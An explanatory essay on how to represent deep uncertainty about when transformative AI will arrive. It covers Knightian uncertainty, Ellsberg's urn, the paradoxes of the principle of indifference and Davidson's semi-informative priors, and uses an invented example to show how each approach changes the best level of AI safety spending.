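# How to represent deep uncertainty about transformative AI, and what follows for safety investment

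## What is deeply uncertain about transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) used the term in roughly that sense in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which gives the background to a charitable funder's plan to make AI risk a priority. Nobody knows when such AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be or which precautions will work, but governments, companies and charities still have to decide how much to spend on safety.

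Philosophers, economists and policy analysts have long disagreed about how to represent ignorance this deep. One could assign a probability of one half, spread probability over many possible dates, give only a range, or decline to give any probability. Each option goes with its own rules for deciding, so the choice can determine whether a given budget looks wise or wasteful.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related idea that concerns ability. It means AI about as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. An AI system could meet that definition while the economy stayed much as before, and AI that falls short of AGI might still transform the world.

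Neither transformative AI nor AGI has a sharp threshold. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of transformative AI and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, including those that refer to the industrial revolution, because it is unclear what would count as a comparable change. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, offers three markers: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims conflicted with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it plainly from the valley and make sensible plans for it, but once inside they cannot agree on when they entered. By early 2026 people already disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, and an article in *Nature* argued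 that the best existing systems qualified.

### Three unknowns

People who debate AI policy often conflate three questions: when transformative AI will arrive, how much harm it will do, and whether a given precaution would reduce that harm. An answer to one doesn't settle the others, so someone who expects transformative AI within five years may still think it will be beneficial. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) separate the question of whether AGI will transform society from the question of whether the change would be good or bad. They point out that the first question is logically prior but tends to be overlooked. Their example is the 2023 statement in which AI researchers and others warned of human extinction. Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was treating it as the shared view of the experts, although experts disagreed about whether AI would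 transform society at all.

Forecasts help least with choosing precautions. Sarma and colleagues observe that learning an event has a 20 percent chance of happening gives a decision-maker little idea whether a particular course of action would change that chance. A funder could be certain that dangerous AI will arrive next year and still have no reason to pay for a programme that does nothing about it. The unknowns also interact. For example, founding a new research field helps far more if transformative AI comes late than if it comes soon, because the field will take years to produce results.

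### The safety-budget example

To weigh unknowns like these, decision theorists usually begin with credences. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability, so someone's credences that an event will and won't happen add up to 1. The philosopher Frank Ramsey tied the idea to betting in 1926. Someone whose credence in an event is 1/3 should think a bet on it at 2 to 1 is fair. If they stake £10, they have credence 1/3 that they will win £20 and credence 2/3 that they will lose £10. The bet's expected value is the sum of each result multiplied by its credence, which here is zero.

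*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes how standard decision theory extends this to any choice. The decision-maker draws a table with the available acts in rows and the possible states of the world in columns, and writes the consequence of each act in each state in the matching cell. They then give each state a probability and choose the act with the best consequences on average, weighted by those probabilities.

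A simple invented case, the safety-budget example, illustrates the procedure. A government must choose how much to spend on AI safety over the next ten years. It can spend nothing (Wait), fund a Modest programme, or fund a Large one. The table gives the loss in each case, which combines money spent and harm suffered, in arbitrary units. The credence that transformative AI arrives within the ten years is *p*.

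| | Arrives within ten years | Does not arrive | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 100*p* |
| Modest | 78 | 8 | 8 + 70*p* |
| Large | 60 | 20 | 20 + 40*p* |

With no safety work, the arrival of transformative AI does 100 units of harm. Modest costs 8 units and prevents 30, for a total loss of 8 + 70 = 78. Large costs 20 and prevents 60, for a total loss of 20 + 40 = 60. If transformative AI does not arrive within the decade, the government loses only what it spent. The expected loss of Modest is therefore 78*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 + 70*p*. The other two expected losses are calculated the same way.

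Moving from Wait to Modest costs 8 for certain and saves 30 with probability *p*, so it pays when 30*p* exceeds 8, or *p* exceeds about 0.27. Moving from Modest to Large costs another 12 and saves another 30 with the same probability, so it pays when *p* exceeds 0.40. Wait is therefore best below about 0.27, Modest from there to 0.40, and Large above 0.40.

The example varies only arrival and holds harm and effectiveness fixed, which is a large simplification. If arrival would do only 50 units of harm, and each programme still prevented the same share of it, the thresholds would rise to about 0.53 and 0.80, and a government with a credence of 0.5 should switch from Large to Wait. Halving the programmes' effectiveness while leaving the harm at 100 would move the thresholds by the same amount. So a government could estimate *p* very well and still get its budget badly wrong if it misjudged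 harm or effectiveness.

### Known and unknown odds

Nobody would dispute the value of *p* for a roulette wheel. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for such cases, where people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from statistics. One of the book's examples is a champagne maker who cannot predict which bottles will burst but can treat the breakage as a fixed cost because the rate is steady. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that no such group exists. Transformative AI fits that description well. Its closest precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and two cases are too few to establish a frequency.

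Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made much the same distinction. He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain. His examples of uncertain matters included the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that "we simply do not know" in such cases, since there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability.

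Both writers then qualified their positions. Keynes observed that the need to act makes people behave as if they had a set of probabilities to multiply and sum. Knight held that whether anyone can measure the odds makes no practical difference in a single, isolated decision. Someone who must bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls, without knowing how many there are of each, has to act as though the chances were equal. If that were right, a government could put 0.5 into the table above and disregard the fact that the number reflected ignorance.

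### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argues that many people do not bet as Knight supposed. In one of its examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player bets on a single ball drawn at random, choosing first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
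|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. Each choice seems sensible alone, but no single set of probabilities fits both. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the player's credences in red, black and yellow. All four bets offer the same prize, so preferring I to II means that *r* is greater than *b*. Preferring IV to III means that *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*, and so *b* is greater than *r*. These conditions contradict each other, whatever the player thinks $100 is worth. A smaller group of people prefer II to I and III to IV, and no set of probabilities fits their choices either, for the same reason.

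A preference for known odds can explain the common pattern. As the right-hand column of the table shows, bets I and IV have known odds and bets II and III do not, and the players choose the known odds each time. Pessimism about the payoffs cannot explain the pattern, because every bet has the same best and worst results.

This pattern breaks the sure-thing principle, a rule central to the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Yellow pays the same on both bets in each pair (nothing in I and II, $100 in III and IV), so it should not affect which bet is better. Savage had shown that people who follow his rules choose as though they held credences. According to Ellsberg, Savage himself broke the rule when tested, and a number of reasonable people stood by their choices after seeing the conflict. Others, such as the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, followed the rules.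 Ellsberg gave no counts and relied on informal questions about hypothetical bets, so his report is weak evidence of how common the pattern is, but the algebra holds for anyone who chooses this way.

Whether such people are reasonable is harder to settle. A defender of Savage can say that nothing favours black over yellow, so each colour has probability 1/3. Then I and II are equally good, III and IV are equally good, and a strict preference for the known odds is a mistake that people should train themselves out of. Ellsberg was willing to assume that a person can always reach some such estimate, but the person can then ask how far to trust it. He used the term "ambiguity" for this uncertainty about which probabilities are right, as opposed to uncertainty with known odds.

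Ambiguity can arise even when there is plenty of information. Ellsberg expected it wherever evidence conflicts or people's expectations differ widely, and he gave the results of research and development as one example. There are many published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and they differ by decades.

### Deep uncertainty and two kinds of indifference

Ellsberg's player at least knows the colours of the balls and what each bet pays. Policy analysts use a wider term, "deep uncertainty", for situations where people may not know even that. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies it where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that relate the main forces at work, the probabilities of the key variables, or how to value different outcomes. Helgeson adds doubt about which actions are available now or will be later. Long-range planning is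 a typical use. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) took sustainable development as its test case, and analysts have since built a family of methods for planning under deep uncertainty.

Transformative AI is deeply uncertain on each of these counts. Fisher and Severini trace much of the dispute over whether AI will transform society to rival views of how technology changes. On one view, each technology levels off but the next takes over at a steeper rate, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Sceptics doubt that AI will meet such expectations. This is a disagreement about the model, which comes before any disagreement about probabilities. People also disagree about values. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept identical forecasts and still weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.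 In the safety-budget example, they would enter different losses in the table.

Somebody in this position may well claim to be indifferent, which can mean two things. The first is giving the possibilities equal probability because nothing favours one over another, as Knight's bettor does with the red and black balls. If the possibilities are arrival and non-arrival within ten years, *p* is 0.5, and the expected losses are 50 for Wait, 43 for Modest and 40 for Large. On that reading, a government that has no idea which will happen should fund the Large programme.

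Indifference can also mean carrying on as before. Keynes counted this among the main ways people cope with the future, saying that they largely ignore changes whose character they know nothing about. In the example, this habit leads to Wait, the worst of the three options at even odds. Forethought's essay compares it to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also find no eruption credible. Waiting can still be the right choice. At *p* = 0.2, with the losses in the table, its expected loss is 20, against 22 and 28 for the other two options. But a government that waits out of habit will also wait at *p* = 0.9, where its expected loss is 90, compared with 56 for the Large programme.

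## Does having no idea mean fifty-fifty?

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen offered ignorance about AI as a reason to press ahead with it. He pointed out that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era had much idea what would follow, and thought people could foresee the effects of AI no better. He recommended "radical agnosticism" to those who feared human extinction, a view on which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He concluded that society should "take the plunge".

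Ignorance was only part of his case. He also thought that AI would bring immense benefits, and that the long stability most Americans had known was ending anyway, so things could not stay as they were. He supported technical work on making AI safe and had funded some of it.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that having no idea what will happen is no reason to expect things to be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that uncertainty shouldn't reassure anyone. Alexander argued that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, and illustrated this with a question made of nonsense words, "are bloxors greeblic?" Anyone who gives a different number is relying on something they know, and should say what it is.

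Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction at the time was 33 percent rather than 50. In a later post, Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he explained that zero knowledge would mean 50 percent, but that nobody has zero knowledge. People know, for example, that most technologies do not destroy the world. He also defended using one number for very different states of knowledge. The chance of heads is 50 percent for a fair coin, for a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes somebody has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". In Alexander's view, the number describes the balance between the outcomes and leaves out how much anyone knows about them.

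Cowen and Alexander both got from ignorance to probability by counting possibilities. Cowen had many possible futures in mind, so each came out unlikely, while Alexander's rule counts only two possibilities, true and false. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which is killing everyone, and conclude that the risk is 1 percent. Alexander objected that the items on such a list need not be equally specific or equally likely. But the same objection applies to a list of two, because "AI destroys humanity" describes one sort of future and its denial covers all the rest. The coins are a special case, because swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" would leave the person's evidence unchanged.

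### The principle of indifference

Alexander and Knight's bettor both relied on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. The idea is as old as probability theory. *Indifference* (van Fraassen, 1989) traces it to a 1678 memorandum in which the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz held that equally possible cases have the same probability.

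In *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, the philosopher Greg Novack argues that someone who has no more reason to believe A than B, and no more reason to believe B than A, ought not to believe either more than the other. This version of the principle is appealing because leaning one way would mean holding an opinion without any grounds for it.

The principle has also produced a correct prediction. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a ruled floor will cross a line. He treated all positions and angles of the needle as equally likely and calculated that, if the lines are two needle lengths apart, the chance is 1/π, or about 32 percent. Experiments have since closely matched his figure. Van Fraassen accepts the result but denies that reason alone established it, because the needles might have fallen otherwise.

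Other early uses were harder to check. Daniel Bernoulli argued that the planets' orbits had not lined up by chance. The orbits of the six known planets all lay within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90, so he put the probability at 1/12 to the sixth power, or about 3 in 10 million. Buffon made a similar argument from the angles between the orbits. He took one planet as fixed, allowed a possible 180 degrees for each of the other five, and got about 1 in 10 million. The threefold gap was harmless because both men needed only a tiny number, but a gap that size would matter a good deal to a government whose choice of budget depends on whether a credence is above 0.27 or 0.40.

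### How the list of cases picks the budget

To apply the principle, a person first needs a partition, a division of the possibilities into cases that exclude each other and leave nothing out. Suppose the government in the safety-budget example has no idea when transformative AI will arrive and gives equal credence to every case on its list. The table shows the expected losses for three different lists.

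| Cases on the list | Credence in arrival within ten years | Wait | Modest | Large | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within ten years; not within ten years | 1/2 | 50 | 43 | 40 | Large |
| Within ten years; later; never | 1/3 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 33.3 | Modest |
| Within ten years; in ten to fifty years; after fifty years; never | 1/4 | 25 | 25.5 | 30 | Wait |

The government knows as much about AI in the last row as in the first. The rows differ only in how finely they divide the futures in which AI does not come soon. If the government divided the near future instead, into arrival within five years, arrival in five to ten years, and everything else, its credence in arrival within ten years would rise to 2/3 and Large would be the best budget by a wide margin. An official who already favoured one of the three budgets could draw up a list of futures to justify it.

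This problem is called partition dependence, because the probability of an event depends on how the possibilities are divided. It leads to a contradiction, since all the lists are accurate and the government can accept all of them. Its credence in arrival within ten years would then have to be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 at the same time.

Sticking to yes-or-no questions does not help. If total uncertainty about a statement always means 50 percent, the government should give 50 percent each to arrival within ten years, later arrival and no arrival at all. These outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 percent, but here they add up to 150. Alexander could fairly answer that someone who knows the three statements compete is no longer totally uncertain, but then his rule hardly ever applies. Anyone who understands "within ten years" knows that there are later years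 too. Bloxors are different only because nobody knows what the words mean, so nobody can list the alternatives.

In some problems the right list of outcomes seems obvious. Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, defends the principle with a thought experiment in which a person's confidence in any one outcome should intuitively fall as more outcomes become possible. In a raffle, for example, each extra ticket lowers every other ticket's chance of winning. But splitting "not within ten years" into "later" and "never" differs from selling another ticket, because both possibilities existed before the government named them separately.

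### Dates, speeds and cubes

Dividing time as finely as possible and treating every moment alike does not avoid the choice of list. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed why at the end of the nineteenth century. In his best-known puzzle, someone throws a stick at random across a circle, and the part of the stick's line inside the circle forms a chord. How likely is the chord to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle? The answer is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over the chord's distance from the centre, 1/3 if we spread it over the points on the circumference where the chord might end, and 1/4 if we spread it over the possible positions of the chord's midpoint inside the circle.

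Van Fraassen uses a simpler case. A factory makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 centimetres long. How likely is it that a given cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less? If all lengths up to 2 centimetres are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to 4 square centimetres, and a cube with a 1-centimetre edge has faces of 1 square centimetre, so if all areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. Its volume is 1 cubic centimetre out of a possible 8, so if all volumes are equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

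AI forecasts have the same difficulty, because people can describe the unknown as a date or as a rate of progress. Suppose transformative AI is 50 units of progress away, and progress runs at a constant but unknown speed of 1 to 10 units a year. It would then arrive in 5 to 50 years.

A government that treats all arrival dates in that range as equally likely sets *p* at 5/45, or 11 percent, because 5 of the 45 years fall within the next ten. With the losses in the safety-budget example, it should choose Wait. A government that treats all speeds as equally likely sets *p* at 56 percent, because arrival within ten years requires a speed of at least 5, and speeds from 5 to 10 make up 5/9 of the range. It should choose Large. The answers differ because equal changes in speed produce unequal changes in arrival time. Going from 1 unit a year to 2 brings arrival forward by 25 years, but going from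 9 to 10 brings it forward by about seven months.

Henri Poincaré and the physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that closer attention to the symmetries of a problem could rescue the principle. For quantities that cannot fall below zero, such as lengths and speeds, the answer should not depend on the choice of unit. The only way of spreading the probability that meets this condition gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio. A speed between 1 and 2 is then as likely as one between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8.

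The method makes dates and speeds agree here. Speeds from 5 to 10 cover one doubling, and the whole range from 1 to 10 covers about 3.3 doublings, so *p* is 1/3.3, or about 30 percent. Arrival in 5 to 10 years also covers one doubling, out of the same 3.3 between 5 and 50 years. The government should choose Modest, which beats Wait by only one unit.

The agreement does not hold for every pair of quantities. Van Fraassen credits the philosopher Peter Milne with showing where it fails, using an old puzzle about a glass that holds 10 cubic centimetres of wine and water, with at least 1 of each. How likely is it that at least half is water? Assigning equal probability to equal ratios gives about 27 percent when applied to water's share of the whole, but 50 percent when applied to the ratio of wine to water. The method gives consistent answers when one quantity is a multiple or a power of another,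 but not when converting between them also requires addition.

A small change to the AI case causes this. Suppose progress starts only after two years of construction, so that arrival takes between 7 and 52 years. Applying equal ratios to speed now gives *p* = 20 percent, and applying them to the date gives 18 percent. Wait is the better choice at either figure, so the budget stays the same, but two descriptions of the same facts have again produced different probabilities.

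Jaynes conceded that the wine-and-water case remained ambiguous. He thought "complete ignorance" was too vague to determine a probability distribution until someone specified which changes of description leave the problem the same. For AI, specifying that would require a view about how progress works, which a government with no idea lacks.

### Counting the ways to survive

Partition dependence has already affected published estimates of the danger from AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, set out four ways in which humanity might survive:

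- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have destructive goals.

They treat these as layers of protection, so that humanity is doomed only if all four fail. "Doom" here includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and the loss of people's power to shape their own lives, as well as extinction. Each layer's chance of failing assumes that the earlier layers have failed, and multiplying the four chances gives the probability of doom. If every layer has a 50 percent chance of success, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. Small disagreements about the layers grow quickly when multiplied.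 A 10 percent chance of success at every layer gives a 66 percent chance of doom, while a 90 percent chance of success gives one in ten thousand.

Cappelen and colleagues attribute the 50 percent figures to a "moderate optimist". Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds that if the figures came from indifference instead, the total would depend on how the layers are described.

| Description of the layers | Probability of doom |
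|---|---|
| Four layers, each with even odds | 6.25% |
| Oversight divided into two methods | 9.4% |
| Oversight divided into three methods | 10.4% |
| Four layers plus one for unknown ways to survive | 3.1% |
| Four layers plus four unknown ways to survive | 0.39% |

For the second row, Grossi observes that people might oversee powerful AI with the help of other AI that is already aligned, or by some other means. Someone indifferent between the two would assign each half of oversight's 50 percent chance of success. If alignment has failed, aligned AI is unavailable and only the other 25 percent remains. Oversight then fails with probability 0.75, and the probability of doom rises to 9.375 percent. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33 percent, but it is 50 percent. The third row adds a method that depends on a research ban, so each of the three methods gets a third of the 50 percent.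 If the ban and alignment have both failed, only one method is still possible, and oversight fails with probability 5/6.

A different starting point would change this calculation. Cappelen and colleagues consider oversight only after supposing that alignment has failed. Someone who starts there, with no idea whether oversight would work without aligned AI, could give it a 50 percent chance, which brings the total back to 6.25 percent. Grossi has a good point that doesn't depend on indifference. If aligned AI is the best hope of controlling dangerous AI, a failure of alignment also makes oversight less likely to work. But that is a claim about technology, and it would need a technical argument.

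The last two rows lower the probability of doom instead. Cappelen and colleagues say their list could include another entry for other survival stories, though they doubt it would vindicate the strong optimists. With even odds, one such entry halves the probability of doom. If the entry contains four separate stories, each with even odds, the probability falls to 0.39 percent. That is still about forty times the strong optimist's figure, but far below the 5 percent that they think fairly conservative assumptions support.

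Grossi doubts that anyone could settle on a number for the extra layer, because it consists of possibilities nobody has thought of. Bell Laboratories, for example, at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones. Grossi concludes that there is probably no basis for giving doom a specific number or even a range, and that any figure would depend on what one assumes about the unknown possibilities.

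Adding one layer for the unknown could easily change which budget is best. If the harm in the safety-budget example is proportional to the chance of doom, the extra layer cuts that harm from 100 units to 50. By the earlier calculation, a government with a credence of 0.5 in arrival should then switch from Large to Wait.

### White's defence

The philosopher Roger White argues that the paradoxes don't count against the principle of indifference. The principle tells people to assign equal probabilities when their evidence gives them no more reason to believe one possibility than another. White thinks the paradoxes arise because people assume their evidence is balanced in this way when it isn't. His example is a variant of the cube factory in which the factory makes square plates, and his argument also applies to the safety budget.

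Suppose the government judges that its evidence is symmetrical between "within ten years" and "not within ten years". It also judges, from the three-case list, that its evidence is symmetrical between "within ten years" and "later". If symmetry carries over from one pair to the next, the evidence must also be symmetrical between "later" and "not within ten years". But it can't be, because the government has more reason to believe "not within ten years", which is true whenever "later" is true and also if transformative AI never arrives.

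The contradiction arises before anyone assigns a probability or uses the principle of indifference. At least one of the judgements of symmetry must therefore be wrong, and White concludes that the principle does not cause the contradiction.

Novack also wants to save the principle but thinks White gives up too much. The visitor to the factory is assumed to know nothing that bears on the size of the plates, yet White has to say that in at least one of the puzzles the visitor has more reason to believe one answer than another. It is hard to see where that reason could come from. Someone drawn to the principle of indifference will probably also think that knowing nothing relevant to a question means having symmetrical evidence about it.

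Novack instead denies that symmetry carries over. A witness glimpses a getaway car, and the police show her a long row of colour samples in which each looks exactly like its neighbour. She never has more reason to pick one neighbour over the other, but if the first sample is red and the last is blue, she may have an excellent reason to pick one of those over the other. So symmetry can hold between all neighbours but not between the two ends. The example is convincing for colours, but it depends on differences too small to see. Nobody would mix up "within ten years", "later" and "never", so White's argument may still hold there. A more promising doubt is that having no more reason to believe one thing than another might mean only that the evidence offers no way to compare them, in which case there is less reason to expect symmetry to carry over.

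*Impermissive Bayesianism* also rejects White's defence, as part of a wider argument about whether evidence always dictates a single rational opinion. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects to indifference principles in general, partly because they lead to incoherence in paradoxical cases and partly because they usually confuse risk with uncertainty. On that view, we should not treat all of Alexander's coins of known and unknown bias the same way. Philosophy, et cetera's *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008) summarises White's separate argument, based on a game with a marked coin, for answering 1/2 instead of giving a range.

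Even if White is right, his defence of the principle doesn't give the government a probability. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* distinguishes two versions of the principle. The weaker one, which it attributes to Keynes and White, requires equal credence only where the evidence is symmetrical. The stronger one adds that, without evidence, every possibility a person recognises is symmetrical with every other. A government with no evidence needs the stronger version to arrive at a number, but White defends only the weaker one. He shows that at least one of the government's judgements is mistaken, but not which one, so the government can't choose between 1/2 and 1/3. Novack's version doesn't help with the budget either, because it allows people to treat two claims alike by suspending judgement about both, which leaves no probability to multiply by the losses in the table.

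### What people mean by 50 percent

People say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and they often don't mean it as a probability. In surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many respondents had answered exactly 50. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) reports two studies in which this surplus appeared when people could write in any number and vanished when they chose from a scale with the options spelled out. The researchers concluded that the open question had led some people to use 50 to express having no idea.

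Later work tried to separate the two meanings. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, considered how analysts could redistribute the surplus answers over other numbers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each answer was a good estimate or meant they did not know the chances. The researchers expected 50 percent to mean "don't know" more often than other answers did, especially among people with little education or numerical skill.

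A government that consults advisers about AI could ask the same follow-up question. Suppose ten advisers put the chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years at 10 percent, and ten others say 50 percent because they have no idea. The average is 30 percent, for which the safety-budget table lists Modest, although the ten advisers who have a view would all choose Wait.

Partition dependence also affects people who have never heard of the principle of indifference. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, studied a common procedure in which an analyst lists events and asks someone to assign a probability to each. They found that the answers tend towards equal probabilities for whatever events are on the list. They attribute this to people starting with equal probabilities and then adjusting too little for what they know.

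Suppose an adviser's knowledge supports a 20 percent chance of arrival within ten years, but she starts from an equal split among the cases she is given and adjusts only halfway towards that figure. Given two cases, she starts at 50 percent and stops at 35, which favours Modest. Given four, she starts at 25 percent and stops at 22.5, which favours Wait. The number of outcomes listed in a survey of AI experts could skew their answers in the same way.

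The effect persists when people are asked for a range instead of a single probability. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability for each event. They could have used the range to avoid committing to equal shares, but their answers still depended on how the experimenters had divided up the possibilities.

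## Can one broad distribution express the ignorance?

Someone who believes in ordinary credences can accept all the objections to fifty-fifty and attribute the problems to crude starting points. A government knows at least a little about how long hard research takes and how long people have worked on AI. On this view, it should use that knowledge to spread its credence over many possible arrival dates. The width of the spread expresses its ignorance, and *p* is the share of its credence on dates within the next ten years.

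### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising on any given day, and that all values of this chance between 0 and 1 are initially equally likely. Each sunrise makes the higher values more likely, and after *N* sunrises the probability of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This formula, called the rule of succession, gives the same answer as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of days on which the sun rose.

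*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) counts each year since 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research, as one failed attempt to build AGI. After *n* failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success in the next year. With the 64 failures up to 2020, the rule gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson, who worked for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, thought this figure too high. The rule starts from even odds, so it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, which is another case of partition dependence. It is 83 percent if each attempt lasts two years and 99 percent if each lasts a month.

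After seventy years of failure, the choice of unit barely affects the result. For the next ten years, the rule now gives 11 percent if an attempt lasts a decade, and about 12 percent if it lasts a year or a month. The assumption of even odds at the start still matters a good deal.

### How hard did the problem look in 1956?

Davidson's repair was to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. Call it 1/*m*. After *n* failures, the chance for the next year is then 1/(*m* + *n*). To find the chance of success within *k* years, first multiply together the chances of failing in each of them:

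(*m* + *n* − 1)/(*m* + *n*) × (*m* + *n*)/(*m* + *n* + 1) × … × (*m* + *n* + *k* − 2)/(*m* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*m* + *n* − 1)/(*m* + *n* + *k* − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success, *k*/(*m* + *n* + *k* − 1). The table applies the formula to the next ten years, with *n* = 70.

| Chance in the first year (1/*m*) | Years from 1956 for an even chance of AGI | Chance in the next ten years |
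|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 0.9% |

With the losses in the safety-budget example, Wait is best in every row. If arrival did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, and each programme still prevented the same share of it, Modest would be worth choosing at arrival probabilities above about 2.7 percent and Large above 4 percent. A government that set *m* at 100 should then choose Large, while one that set it at 300 should choose Wait by a narrow margin.

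To choose a value for *m*, Davidson looked at reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. Eleven major achievements of science and engineering had taken a median of 75 years, but a list of successes overstates the odds, so a cautious estimate was 1/300. Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that the first-year chance of AGI should be below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures are solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, though proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. The fourth class, everything that scientists were trying to build in 2020, served as a check. If the same method predicted implausibly many transformative inventions from that class, its starting chances must be too high.

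Davidson chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value, and called all the arguments for it fairly weak. He included the reference classes because they yielded usable numbers, and others might have been more relevant.

The estimate also depends on the unit of effort. With the central value, counting calendar years gave a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Counting growth in the total work done by AI researchers gave 8 percent, and counting growth in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems gave 15 percent. These estimates were higher because research work and computing power were both growing fast. Davidson averaged over these versions, allowed some probability that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

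### What the prior leaves out

A prior is the credence someone holds before considering a given body of evidence. Davidson called this one semi-informative because it uses only a little evidence. It is what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since received only one report a year, stating how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. They would not know what the latest systems can do or how quickly they are improving.

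This omission has grown more serious since 2021. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6 percent. But AI systems became much more capable in those years, and forecasters who saw this came to expect AGI sooner. Forethought's essay reports that by 2026, many people known for expecting slow progress were saying that human-level AI was only ten or twenty years away.

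Davidson meant the semi-informative prior as a starting point to update with other evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky used it to judge how strong the case for early arrival needed to be. The prior gave 13 percent for AGI by 2060, and his own estimate for transformative AI by 2060 was about 50 percent. He thought the difference was small enough for specific evidence about AI to justify. A government that lacks such evidence, or doesn't know how to interpret it, is left with the 13 percent.

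### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord instead argues for a broad distribution from expert disagreement. Well-informed experts from different fields, with different insights, have disagreed about arrival dates for years. Anyone who holds a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that experts whose dates fall outside it see things more clearly. Ord finds this unreasonable, because when two equally able people disagree, each should expect the other to be right about half the time.

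He adds that the experts' own distributions are broad. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is known for expecting transformative AI early, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

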